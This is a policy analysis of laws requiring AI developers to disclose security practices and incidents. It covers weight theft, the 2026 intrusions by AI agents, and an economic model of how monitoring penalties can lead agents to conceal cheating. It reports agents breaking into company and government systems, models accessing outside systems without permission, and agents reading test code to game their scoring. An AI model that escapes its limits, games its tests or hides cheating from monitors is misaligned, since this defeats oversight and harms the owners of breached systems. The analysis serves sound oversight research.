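An intrusion in October 2026 shows how much falls outside these definitions. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The company said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-hunting programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

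The table applies the definitions in California's law and the FRONTIER Act to the intrusion and to two more serious versions of it.

| What happens | California S.B. 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The intruders reach business systems only, as in October 2026 | No report | No report |
| They also copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| They copy the weights, and someone dies as a result | Report within 15 days of discovering the incident | Report within 72 hours of learning of the copying |

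On the published facts, neither text would have required Anthropic to report the intrusion, though officials and other developers could use information about it. AI agents got into a leading developer's systems in half a day through another company's software, which other developers may also use. Salary records could help a foreign intelligence service identify employees to bribe, and internal messages can reveal training methods. Data breach laws might require notice to customers whose details leaked, depending on the type of details, but those laws protect people's information rather than models.

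The public learned of the intrusion because Cathedral announced it. A criminal group would have had no reason to announce it, and Anthropic, if it had detected the intrusion, could have kept it secret under both texts.

The EU's Code puts the reporting duty on the developer whose model was involved in the breach. If Cathedral's agents ran on another signatory's model and the breach was serious enough, that signatory might have to report it, while Anthropic, the victim, might not.

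### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would cover more events but keep the reports more secret. It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about several kinds of incidents and dangerous capabilities. The Secretary would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

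The bill would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights and theft of weights, even if no injury results. They would also have to report an attempted theft if they reasonably judge that it had "a credible prospect" of success. The requirement also covers near misses in which a theft was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but was prevented only by luck or someone else's conduct.

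The near-miss rule might have applied to the Cathedral intrusion. Anthropic would probably have had to report it if the agents had found an open route to the weights and stopped only because the researchers chose to stop, but not if Anthropic's own barriers had kept the agents away from the weights. The developer would make that judgement itself, at least at first.

In return, developers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer that filed them. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, but they could use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the duty to report. The developer would remain liable for an incident if someone could prove the case with independently obtained evidence.

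These protections should make companies more candid, especially about near misses that nobody else would discover. But they could also limit how the government can act on what it learns. If Northmoor reported that a thief had nearly succeeded because 40 engineers had unrestricted access, officials could respond to the immediate threat but could not use the report to impose a two-person rule on Northmoor.

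California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A federal deadline of seven days would be shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, so a developer might still have to send separate reports to those two states.

### Self-written promises and "trust but verify"

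Critics object that the state laws hold companies only to promises the companies wrote themselves, which encourages them to promise little. In New York, for example, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

A developer can also withdraw a promise. If Northmoor had promised to follow a two-person rule for copying weights, it could drop the rule on 1 May and publish the revised framework with a justification by 31 May. The public might therefore rely for up to 30 days on a safeguard that no longer existed. The justification does not need any official's approval.

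The earlier version of New York's bill would have partly answered this criticism. It required developers to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". It also required enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed its own rules. Northmoor's one-sentence entry would almost certainly have failed both tests. But an official would still have had to decide what was reasonable, and experts disagree about which measures would stop the strongest attackers.

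Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify". They argue that legislators do not yet know which security rules work, so they should first require companies to disclose their practices. Outsiders can then compare developers and notice when one withdraws a commitment, and legislators can later use the disclosures as evidence for stricter rules. The legislature makes a similar case in its findings at the start of S.B. 53, where it cites the value of "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and leaves room for further legislation.

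The reply depends on the published statements being true. The state laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Northmoor, for example, could not lawfully claim to have a two-person rule if it did not have one. California and Illinois also protect employees who report certain dangers and violations, and Illinois requires an annual audit.

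The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point because its ban on false statements covers only the transparency report that accompanies each model, while developers would describe how they secure model weights mainly in the framework. A company that claimed in its framework to have a safeguard it lacked would probably breach its separate duty to comply with the framework, but the government would have to bring the case for that breach rather than for the false statement.

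"Trust but verify" is a fairly good defence of the duty to publish frameworks. Even a vague framework gives journalists, customers and legislators something to question, and a conspicuously short entry on weight security is a kind of evidence. The phrase is a much weaker defence of the incident rules. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. A theft of weights that has injured nobody will not normally appear in it, because developers do not have to report one. After several years of reports without a theft, legislators could conclude that developers' security is adequate, even though thefts may have gone unreported.

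California's review process may not correct this. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but that review does not cover the definition of an incident. Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' AI laws. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements, and might use that power to ask developers to report every theft of weights. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition, and the deletion of the broader one from the earlier bill would support that objection.

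## What companies disclose voluntarily, and what changes under a mandate

Frontier developers were publicly describing their security more than two years before California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. The first company piloted a frontier safety policy, the voluntary forerunner of the frontier AI framework, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. A fair test of the law therefore compares what companies publish now with what they were publishing by choice.

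### What developers promised before the law

METR's comparison quotes the policies' commitments on protecting model weights. The table summarises eight of these passages. "None" means only that the passage doesn't address the point.

| Developer | Attackers named | Controls named | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states using untargeted methods | Threat modelling, recognised security frameworks, audits, the same criteria for partners' systems | Periodic tests by independent experts |
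| OpenAI | None | Layered defences, access management, secure development | Auditing, as one of six required practices |
| Google DeepMind | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop, depending on the model | None, because it expects the measures to change | None |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, encrypted weights, several layers of defence | Simulated thefts, using outsiders "where appropriate" |
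| Meta | None | Access for a core team or a few experts | None |
| Amazon | None by type | Isolated networks, encryption, hardware login keys, detailed logs | None |
| xAI | A motivated attacker without a state behind it | Measures against large-scale copying of a model's reasoning | None |
| NVIDIA | None | Access for essential staff, "rigorous security protocols" | None |

Anthropic was the most specific about attackers and Amazon about equipment, but none of the eight passages shows how well the defences work. None includes the number of people who can access the weights or the share of staged thefts that the company's monitors caught. Amazon's statement that its systems deal with millions of threats a day comes closest to an operating figure, but it could be true even if Amazon guarded its weights badly.

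xAI made the boldest claim, that its standards were already sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. This is close to SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic may not have fully reached even in 2026, but the passage offers no evidence for the claim. Meta was more cautious. For high-risk models it promised protections against hacking, but for the most dangerous ones it promised them only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The models that most needed protection thus had the promise with the larger escape clause.

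Security levels can mislead even when they are numbered, because companies define them differently. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has its own scale of four levels. Its level 2 is meant to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. A reader who saw "security level 2" in both G42's policy and Google's might think the companies had promised the same thing.

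The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures voluntary disclosure more broadly. It scores companies against 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company makes public. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

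Most of the index covers subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models, so it cannot rank companies by security. IBM lets anyone download the weights of its main models, so it has little reason to fear their theft. A developer with excellent defences would score badly if it kept its training data secret. The index shows that voluntary openness can decline, which is one of the better arguments for a mandate.

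### Frameworks written for S.B. 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before S.B. 53 took effect. The document covers how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the content evolved from practices it had followed for years. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a separate, voluntary policy.

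The new framework was harder to use than the old one. Anthropic put it on a trust portal, a website where customers look up a supplier's security documents. The portal displayed the pages as images and made it difficult to download the file or copy the text. One reader obtained a PDF by using an AI model to intercept the file as the page loaded. S.B. 53 requires a developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but doesn't require a format that people can search or save. If Anthropic later changed a sentence, someone without a saved copy would struggle to find the change.

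Judging by the voluntary passages, S.B. 53 seems to have required little that was new. Anthropic's and Microsoft's passages would easily satisfy its item on weight security, and Meta's probably would too. Even NVIDIA's single sentence might be enough for a company that S.B. 53 covers, but it probably wouldn't meet New York's stricter wording.

The larger change is in legal force. Before 2026, xAI's claim about stopping non-state attackers was part of a voluntary policy. If a large developer makes such a claim in its S.B. 53 framework, the claim must not be materially false, and the company must keep any promise it makes in the framework.

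Outsiders have already tried to hold a company to this duty. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. This is an accusation, not a finding, and it concerns safety more than security. But it shows that even a framework with modest promises can be useful, because a watchdog can compare what a company promised with what it did. Under S.B. 53, only the state's attorney general can take such a complaint to court.

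Some of the most useful evidence about security still comes from outside testing that the law, including S.B. 53, does not require. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the British and American governments' AI institutes unreleased versions of the filters that guard their models. The institutes' testers found jailbreaks and ways to get past the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

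Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about the models they use internally, including roughly how many employees have access and how the company has tested its safeguards. They would give the public summaries and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders. Asking Northmoor how many people have access would reveal far more than asking it to describe its approach.

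### When a company changes its promise

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under this standard, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to protect model weights against most attackers. The revision excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The policy still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, so a reader who saw only that list would miss the exception. If Northmoor adopted the same wording, its standard would not require protection against theft by its 40 engineers, who are best placed to steal the weights.

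No American law required Anthropic to justify that change. S.B. 53 would now require a justification if the commitment were in the company's compliance framework and the change were "material", a term the statute does not define. Removing a whole class of attackers from a security standard seems material, but a developer could call such an edit a clarification.

The second case, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make SL4 an industry-wide recommendation and drop its promise to pause, came after the law took effect. Google DeepMind had already taken a similar position in its policy in 2025, writing that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. Anthropic announced its change openly and gave its reasons, but the change was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas S.B. 53's duty to justify changes applies to the statutory framework. A company that keeps its ambitious promises in a voluntary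 policy and its more modest ones in a compliance document can probably withdraw the ambitious ones without having to justify the change.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this is true only of commitments that a developer chooses to put in the framework. It is sensible to keep other commitments in a separate document, because a company might never promise anything difficult if every goal became a legal duty. But readers need to know which document contains a promise before they rely on it.

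### How the incidents of 2026 became public

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins by AI agents, often during tests, rather than thefts of models. They are still good evidence of how promptly developers admit losing control of a system, and OpenAI's incidents are the most revealing.

In July, Hugging Face reported a breach of its systems, and five days later OpenAI published an account of its models' role. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as Census Bureau data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI said it had found no use of the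 commission's credentials, no changes to the commission's systems and no access to nonpublic information.

OpenAI found this activity through a review of its models' past behaviour and with help from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI. Transluce had come across data on the open web about what some OpenAI agents had done on government sites, and took it to the company. Transluce published a more serious account on the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. It said that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

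Transluce's report shows the value of a second source, because a reader who had only OpenAI's statement would have known about agents reading public information but not about a possible attempt to break in. The difference between the two accounts does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, since the company was still reviewing the report.

OpenAI staff may have seen the problem earlier. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, the company's incident reporting was slow partly because managers did not act on the warnings. A legal deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident would not fix this.

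Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta has reported a testing incident. Anthropic announced its fourth case the day after one of its researchers publicly resigned over the risks of AI, but the timing alone does not show that the resignation prompted the announcement.

S.B. 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires companies to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that already discloses incidents has some reason to want a rule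 that makes its rivals do the same.

California may have received some information privately. S.B. 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the law does not specify what those summaries should include about the models or how the company uses them. A developer could describe an escape from a test environment in detail in its summary or omit it.

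The proposed FRONTIER Act would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face breach, because it does not require an injury. It might still not cover agents that only read public pages on a government website. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it said that notifying an organisation of unexpected model behaviour did not mean there had been a security incident.

### What eleven months of S.B. 53 can show

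By early December 2026, S.B. 53 had been in force for eleven months. Its incident definition did not cover the year's most prominent cases, and outsiders had shown that they would use a company's published promises against it. It was still too early to tell whether the law had made any model harder to steal.

The effect of S.B. 53 is hard to isolate, partly because several other things happened around the same time. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers for inadequate security in August 2026, models became much better at hacking, and the incidents drew intense public attention. A developer that tightened its security in October could have been responding to any of these. There is also no good comparison group, because S.B. 53 covers the leading American developers, and those it leaves out are mostly smaller or foreign.

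Incident counts are also ambiguous. Suppose Northmoor's agents escaped from their test environment ten times in 2025 and its monitors noticed two of the escapes. After the company improved both the environment and the monitors in 2026, there were eight escapes and it noticed six. If Northmoor disclosed every escape it noticed, the number of reported incidents would triple while the real number fell by a fifth. A run of disclosures like OpenAI's could come from worsening control, better detection or greater honesty, and readers cannot tell which from the published numbers.

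Thefts of model weights are too rare to be useful evidence of how good security is. Five developers that each went a year without a theft would together provide no more evidence than Northmoor's five years without one, which were compatible with very weak security.

Measuring the same things every year would provide better evidence. For example, outside testers could stage thefts at each developer in 2026 and again in 2028. If the tests were equally hard and monitors caught a larger share of the thefts in 2028, that would indicate progress. S.B. 53 does not require developers to produce such figures.

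### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about government websites, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

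1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and use. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

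In one respect this is more demanding than S.B. 53, which lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. An independent auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring that let the year's incidents go undetected. However, the controls Mascellino describes mainly concern what a model might do to others, and they include no specific commitment to protect model weights from theft.

The accord also does much less for public disclosure than the statutes do. Its reports go to a committee of the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, tell a regulator about an incident or warn the organisation whose systems its agents entered. If Northmoor signed the accord and its auditor discovered that 40 engineers could copy the weights, the directors would learn about it, but the public might not. S.B. 53 requires a large developer to publish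 at least a brief account of how it secures its weights.

No one has clear power to enforce the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A board committee can discipline the company's managers, and a company that broke its word would risk embarrassment, but neither is comparable to the penalties available under S.B. 53.

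Some companies had already promised more access than the accord requires. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues. Evaluators working inside a company could learn far more about its security than someone reading its framework, but the company could end their access.

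The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Congress showed little sign of doing so that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Early in September, California enacted laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws could make the promise of outside audits more meaningful, because they should give companies and the public a way to tell who is qualified to do them.

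## How disclosure could improve security, and how it could weaken it

Suppose Northmoor discloses that each of its 40 engineers can copy its weights. The disclosure makes the weights safer only if someone reads it, understands it, and can respond in a way that matters to Northmoor, such as by cancelling a contract or offering cheaper insurance. Northmoor must also expect that response. If it does, it may fix the problem before it has to publish anything, so a disclosure rule can work even when few people read the disclosures.

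This chain can break at any step. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common failures in laws that make developers disclose their training data. A "specification gap" exists when the law requires information that cannot serve the law's purpose. For example, people who want to know whether a developer used their personal data need a way to search the dataset, but current laws require only general descriptions. An "enforcement gap" exists when nobody makes sure that companies disclose the information, or that it is true. An "impact gap" exists when accurate information changes nothing. S.B. 53's vague wording on weight security also leaves a specification gap.

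### Who could act on a disclosure

**Customers** have reason to care about prompt injection. A business that buys Northmoor's email agent would lose its own messages in a successful attack, and it can switch if a rival publishes better results from a comparable test. If someone steals the weights, however, the customer's service continues and most of the harm falls on other people. A customer who cares anyway may have no more secure provider to switch to, since OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to be at roughly SL3. Customers can also be given too much to read. Shen and colleagues cite American federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. They would rather write disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

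**Investors** can pay analysts to read a framework, and they would lose money if a rival sold a stolen copy of the model. But they mainly count losses to the company, so they have little financial reason to demand security that protects outsiders, such as a hospital that thieves might attack with the stolen model.

**Insurers** can demand security details from firms privately, so they do not depend on publication. The US Department of Homeland Security, quoted in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), hoped that insurers would reduce successful attacks by offering more cover to firms that take precautions and by basing premiums on how well each firm protects itself. That is plausible for ordinary data breaches, which produce many claims, but insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate a premium for stolen model weights.

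**Courts** can compare what a company published with what it did, but only if someone has the right to sue. Under A.B. 2013, California's law on training data, private plaintiffs must show that the failure to disclose harmed them, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The state can, but only up to $2,500 per violation. As Shen and colleagues point out, a developer that discloses fully may expose itself to much larger copyright or privacy claims, so it may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Northmoor's lawyers would see the same danger in publishing the number 40, because anyone harmed by a theft could use it as evidence.

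**Regulators** may lack the power or the expertise to respond. If Northmoor truthfully describes its security as poor, S.B. 53 does not let an official order it to improve. Checking whether a description is true is also hard, as it has been for American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Those agencies employ many scientists, but few governments have many AI specialists. Even so, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that disclosure helps governments buy AI carefully, design better rules and decide where to use limited enforcement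 staff.

**Other defenders** can benefit most directly, because they can use the information without putting any pressure on Northmoor. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning lets several developers repair their products. Publication can even help the company responsible for an incident. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI recognised the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as its own only after Hugging Face announced the breach. These benefits require fast and technically detailed disclosure, which an annual framework rarely offers.

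For theft of weights, then, outside pressure is weak at most points, and much depends on what a company would spend on security anyway.

### What a company will spend on its own account

The standard model of that decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let t be the probability of an attack, v the probability that an attack succeeds under existing defences, and λ the company's loss if it does. Writing L for tλ, the expected loss without further spending is vL. If the company spends an extra amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

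[v − S(z, v)]L − z

It should stop when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar. The model assumes that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no finite sum buys perfect security. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function:

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

Here α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both classes, the best investment is less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL, and often much less. In the second class, the best investment can be zero for information that is already very exposed, because protecting it costs too much. A training method that hundreds of researchers know by heart might be an example.

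Suppose Northmoor faces a 50% chance of a serious attack on its weights this year, and the attack would have a 50% chance of success. A theft would cost the company $400 million, so its expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that its breach function belongs to the first class with β = 1, and that the first $25 million of extra spending would halve an attack's chance of success, which makes α equal to 0.04 per million dollars. The best investment is then:

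(√(αvL) − 1)/α = (√4 − 1)/0.04 = 25

Northmoor should spend $25 million, a quarter of its expected loss.

Now suppose that the thieves would also do $3.2 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and other outsiders. The table shows how the best investment changes with which losses are counted. The middle row assumes that Northmoor would have to disclose a theft, and that customers would then take away $500 million of business.

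| Losses that count | Loss from a theft | Best extra spending | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northmoor's own | $400 million | $25 million | 25% |
| Northmoor's own, including customers lost through disclosure | $900 million | $50 million | 17% |
| Everyone's, without the lost customers | $3.6 billion | $125 million | 8% |

Raising the budget from $25 million to $125 million would cost $100 million and reduce expected losses across society by $300 million. But only about $33 million of that saving would go to Northmoor, so a self-interested company will not do it. In this example, disclosure doubles Northmoor's spending but leaves it below half of what would be best for everyone. A government would need another tool, such as liability, a subsidy or a binding standard, to close the rest of the gap.

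The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to security budgets at AI companies. In the example, the right amount is 125% of Northmoor's own expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and the theft of a frontier model could involve both. They acknowledged that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and estimates are especially difficult for an event as rare as a theft of weights.

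Even for ordinary losses, the ceiling depends on the assumed breach function. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that satisfy all the original conditions but call for spending up to half the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on how smoothly the function changes brings the figure close to 100%. The original result also assumes that new security spending has no fixed cost, whereas an isolated network for model weights has a large upfront cost.

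The model also treats the likelihood of an attack as fixed, although thieves choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, and finds that an organisation that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does better than one with a fixed plan. Its model covers a single organisation, but if an attack on one AI developer signals attacks on its rivals, the rivals can adjust only if they hear about it, which is a good argument for prompt incident reports.

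### Whether good companies will disclose unprompted

An influential argument in economics implies that if the law forbids companies to lie about their results, governments need not compel them to disclose. Suppose four developers run identical staged thefts, and their monitors catch 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of them. If all four keep quiet, customers can only assume the average, 60%, for each. The best company therefore gains by publishing its result. Customers now assume an average of 50% for the three silent companies, so the one with 70% publishes too, and then the one with 50%. Customers can then work out the last company's result even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

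Most of its assumptions fail for AI security. It assumes that customers can easily verify a company's claims, but testing security can take skilled people weeks. It assumes that companies know how good their own security is, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen. It also assumes that customers draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing, but studies of other markets find that they often don't.

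The most serious problem is that disclosing security details can help attackers. This gives well-protected developers a legitimate reason to say little, but badly protected developers can give the same reason to hide their weaknesses. No leading developer publicly states its RAND security level, and outsiders cannot tell how much of this silence is due to caution rather than embarrassment.

Companies may also keep quiet for commercial reasons. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) shows that a firm may withhold information about quality even if disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price and force competing firms to charge less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses firms that are unsure what their audience wants. An AI developer, for example, might not know whether a strict isolation policy would reassure its customers or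 make them expect slower products.

Dranove and Jin, in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review research on many kinds of product. They ask why companies don't all disclose quality voluntarily to keep buyers from assuming the worst, a process called unravelling, and whether governments should require disclosure. The case for a requirement is strong for AI security, because the market gives companies so little reason to disclose voluntarily.

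### How disclosure can make security worse

Disclosure could weaken security because attackers also read what companies publish. A list of unrepaired flaws or a description of a monitoring system could show them where to begin. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe without revealing specific weaknesses, and the safeguards that catch particular violations, which are riskier to describe. Attackers may include AI systems. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read the paper and code behind the test they were taking to work out how it scored them.

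However, secrecy alone is a weak defence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. They propose publishing general information about risks, but telling those who can repair a specific flaw before telling everyone else. This is sensible, because keeping a flaw secret is only useful if someone uses the time to repair it.

Companies may also satisfy the rule without improving their security. When American law began requiring food labels to disclose sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. A developer could similarly fill its framework with the names of recognised standards. Lawyers have reason to make the text even vaguer. If Northmoor writes that its monitors caught 17 of 20 staged thefts, someone may later prove the figure wrong or use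 it in court. "We regularly test our monitoring" is much safer for the company but nearly useless to a reader. A common format with compulsory figures, which Shen and colleagues recommend for training data, would make this harder.

A duty to publish can also reduce testing. If Northmoor has to publish the result of every staged theft, the easiest thing for it to do is not stage any. Charnock and colleagues report this concern about internal governance, where companies might avoid looking closely at their own practices for fear of having to disclose what they find. The remedy is to make the tests compulsory. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer might use a rival's weaker practices to justify its own, so publication could lower standards.

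### When penalties lead to concealment

Companies may also hide failures that would bring them a penalty. Hochberg models a similar problem in AI agents during training, where a developer penalises the cheating that a monitor detects, and gives precise conditions under which the penalty leads to concealment. The model does not describe companies.

An agent faces a series of tasks, some of which it cannot solve legitimately. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's return by e, cheating reduces it by k, and concealing the cheating reduces it by a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability p and concealed cheating with a lower probability h. As training continues, actions with above-average returns become more common.

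If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the payoffs are:

- **Open cheating:** 1 − p − k
- **Concealed cheating:** 1 − h − c − k
- **Honest work:** (1 − w)(1 − e), where w is the probability the agent assigns to the task being impossible

An agent does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly whenever p − h > c, which means that the drop in the chance of detection outweighs the effort of hiding. On a task that the agent knows to be impossible, honest work earns nothing, so the penalty stops concealed cheating only if h > 1 − c − k. Suppose that c and k are both 0.05, and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating. The expected net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.6 for concealed cheating, and the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to deter it. Because concealment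 leads to fewer alarms, the developer may believe that the penalty has worked.

The penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. Adding a fine to the lost reward makes concealment even more attractive compared with open cheating. A big enough fine can stop both kinds of cheating, provided the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour, but in one of the paper's examples the fine had to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

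Two other responses work better in the model. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that cheating exploits, so that concealment brings no benefit. Or it can reward honest reports that a task is impossible and check a sample of them. The reward for reporting must exceed the reward for concealed cheating. Too little checking invites false reports, but too much leaves some concealment in place. In some simulations, rewarding reports often failed unless the reward came before the penalty.

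Hochberg also analysed 266 published training runs in which developers had penalised signs of deception. Of these, 67 had low deception scores on two checks, but in 33 of the 67, the model's pass rate on a visible test was more than ten percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests, most of which it could not see. A low score was therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. But the data do not show that penalties caused concealment, because large gaps were less common in runs with stronger penalties. The theoretical model's conditions have not been tested for real language models.

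Company managers may face a similar choice to agents in training, although colleagues can report managers and courts can question them. Suppose a law fines Northmoor $10 million for any theft of weights that the regulator learns about, and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a theft that Northmoor does not report. Reporting costs $10 million, while silence costs an expected $2 million. If the law instead fines only unreported thefts, reporting costs Northmoor only the business it loses from the bad news. If that loss is $5 million whether Northmoor reports the theft or the regulator discovers it, the fine must exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper than silence.

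A law should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. The legal protections in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act resemble the model's reward for honest reports. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collects confidential safety reports. Hochberg also proposes that developers report near misses and repairs to an independent body. These reports would include how long developers took to detect the problem, whether they removed its cause and whether an independent check confirmed the repair.

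The paper's test for concealment could also be useful. It compares the monitor used in training with an independent one that is better at detecting concealed cheating. If the training monitor flags less cheating but the independent one still finds a lot, the model is probably hiding it. A regulator could do something similar with unannounced staged thefts. If a developer reported fewer incidents each year while outside testers succeeded as often as before, the reported improvement would be suspect.

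### Different details for different readers

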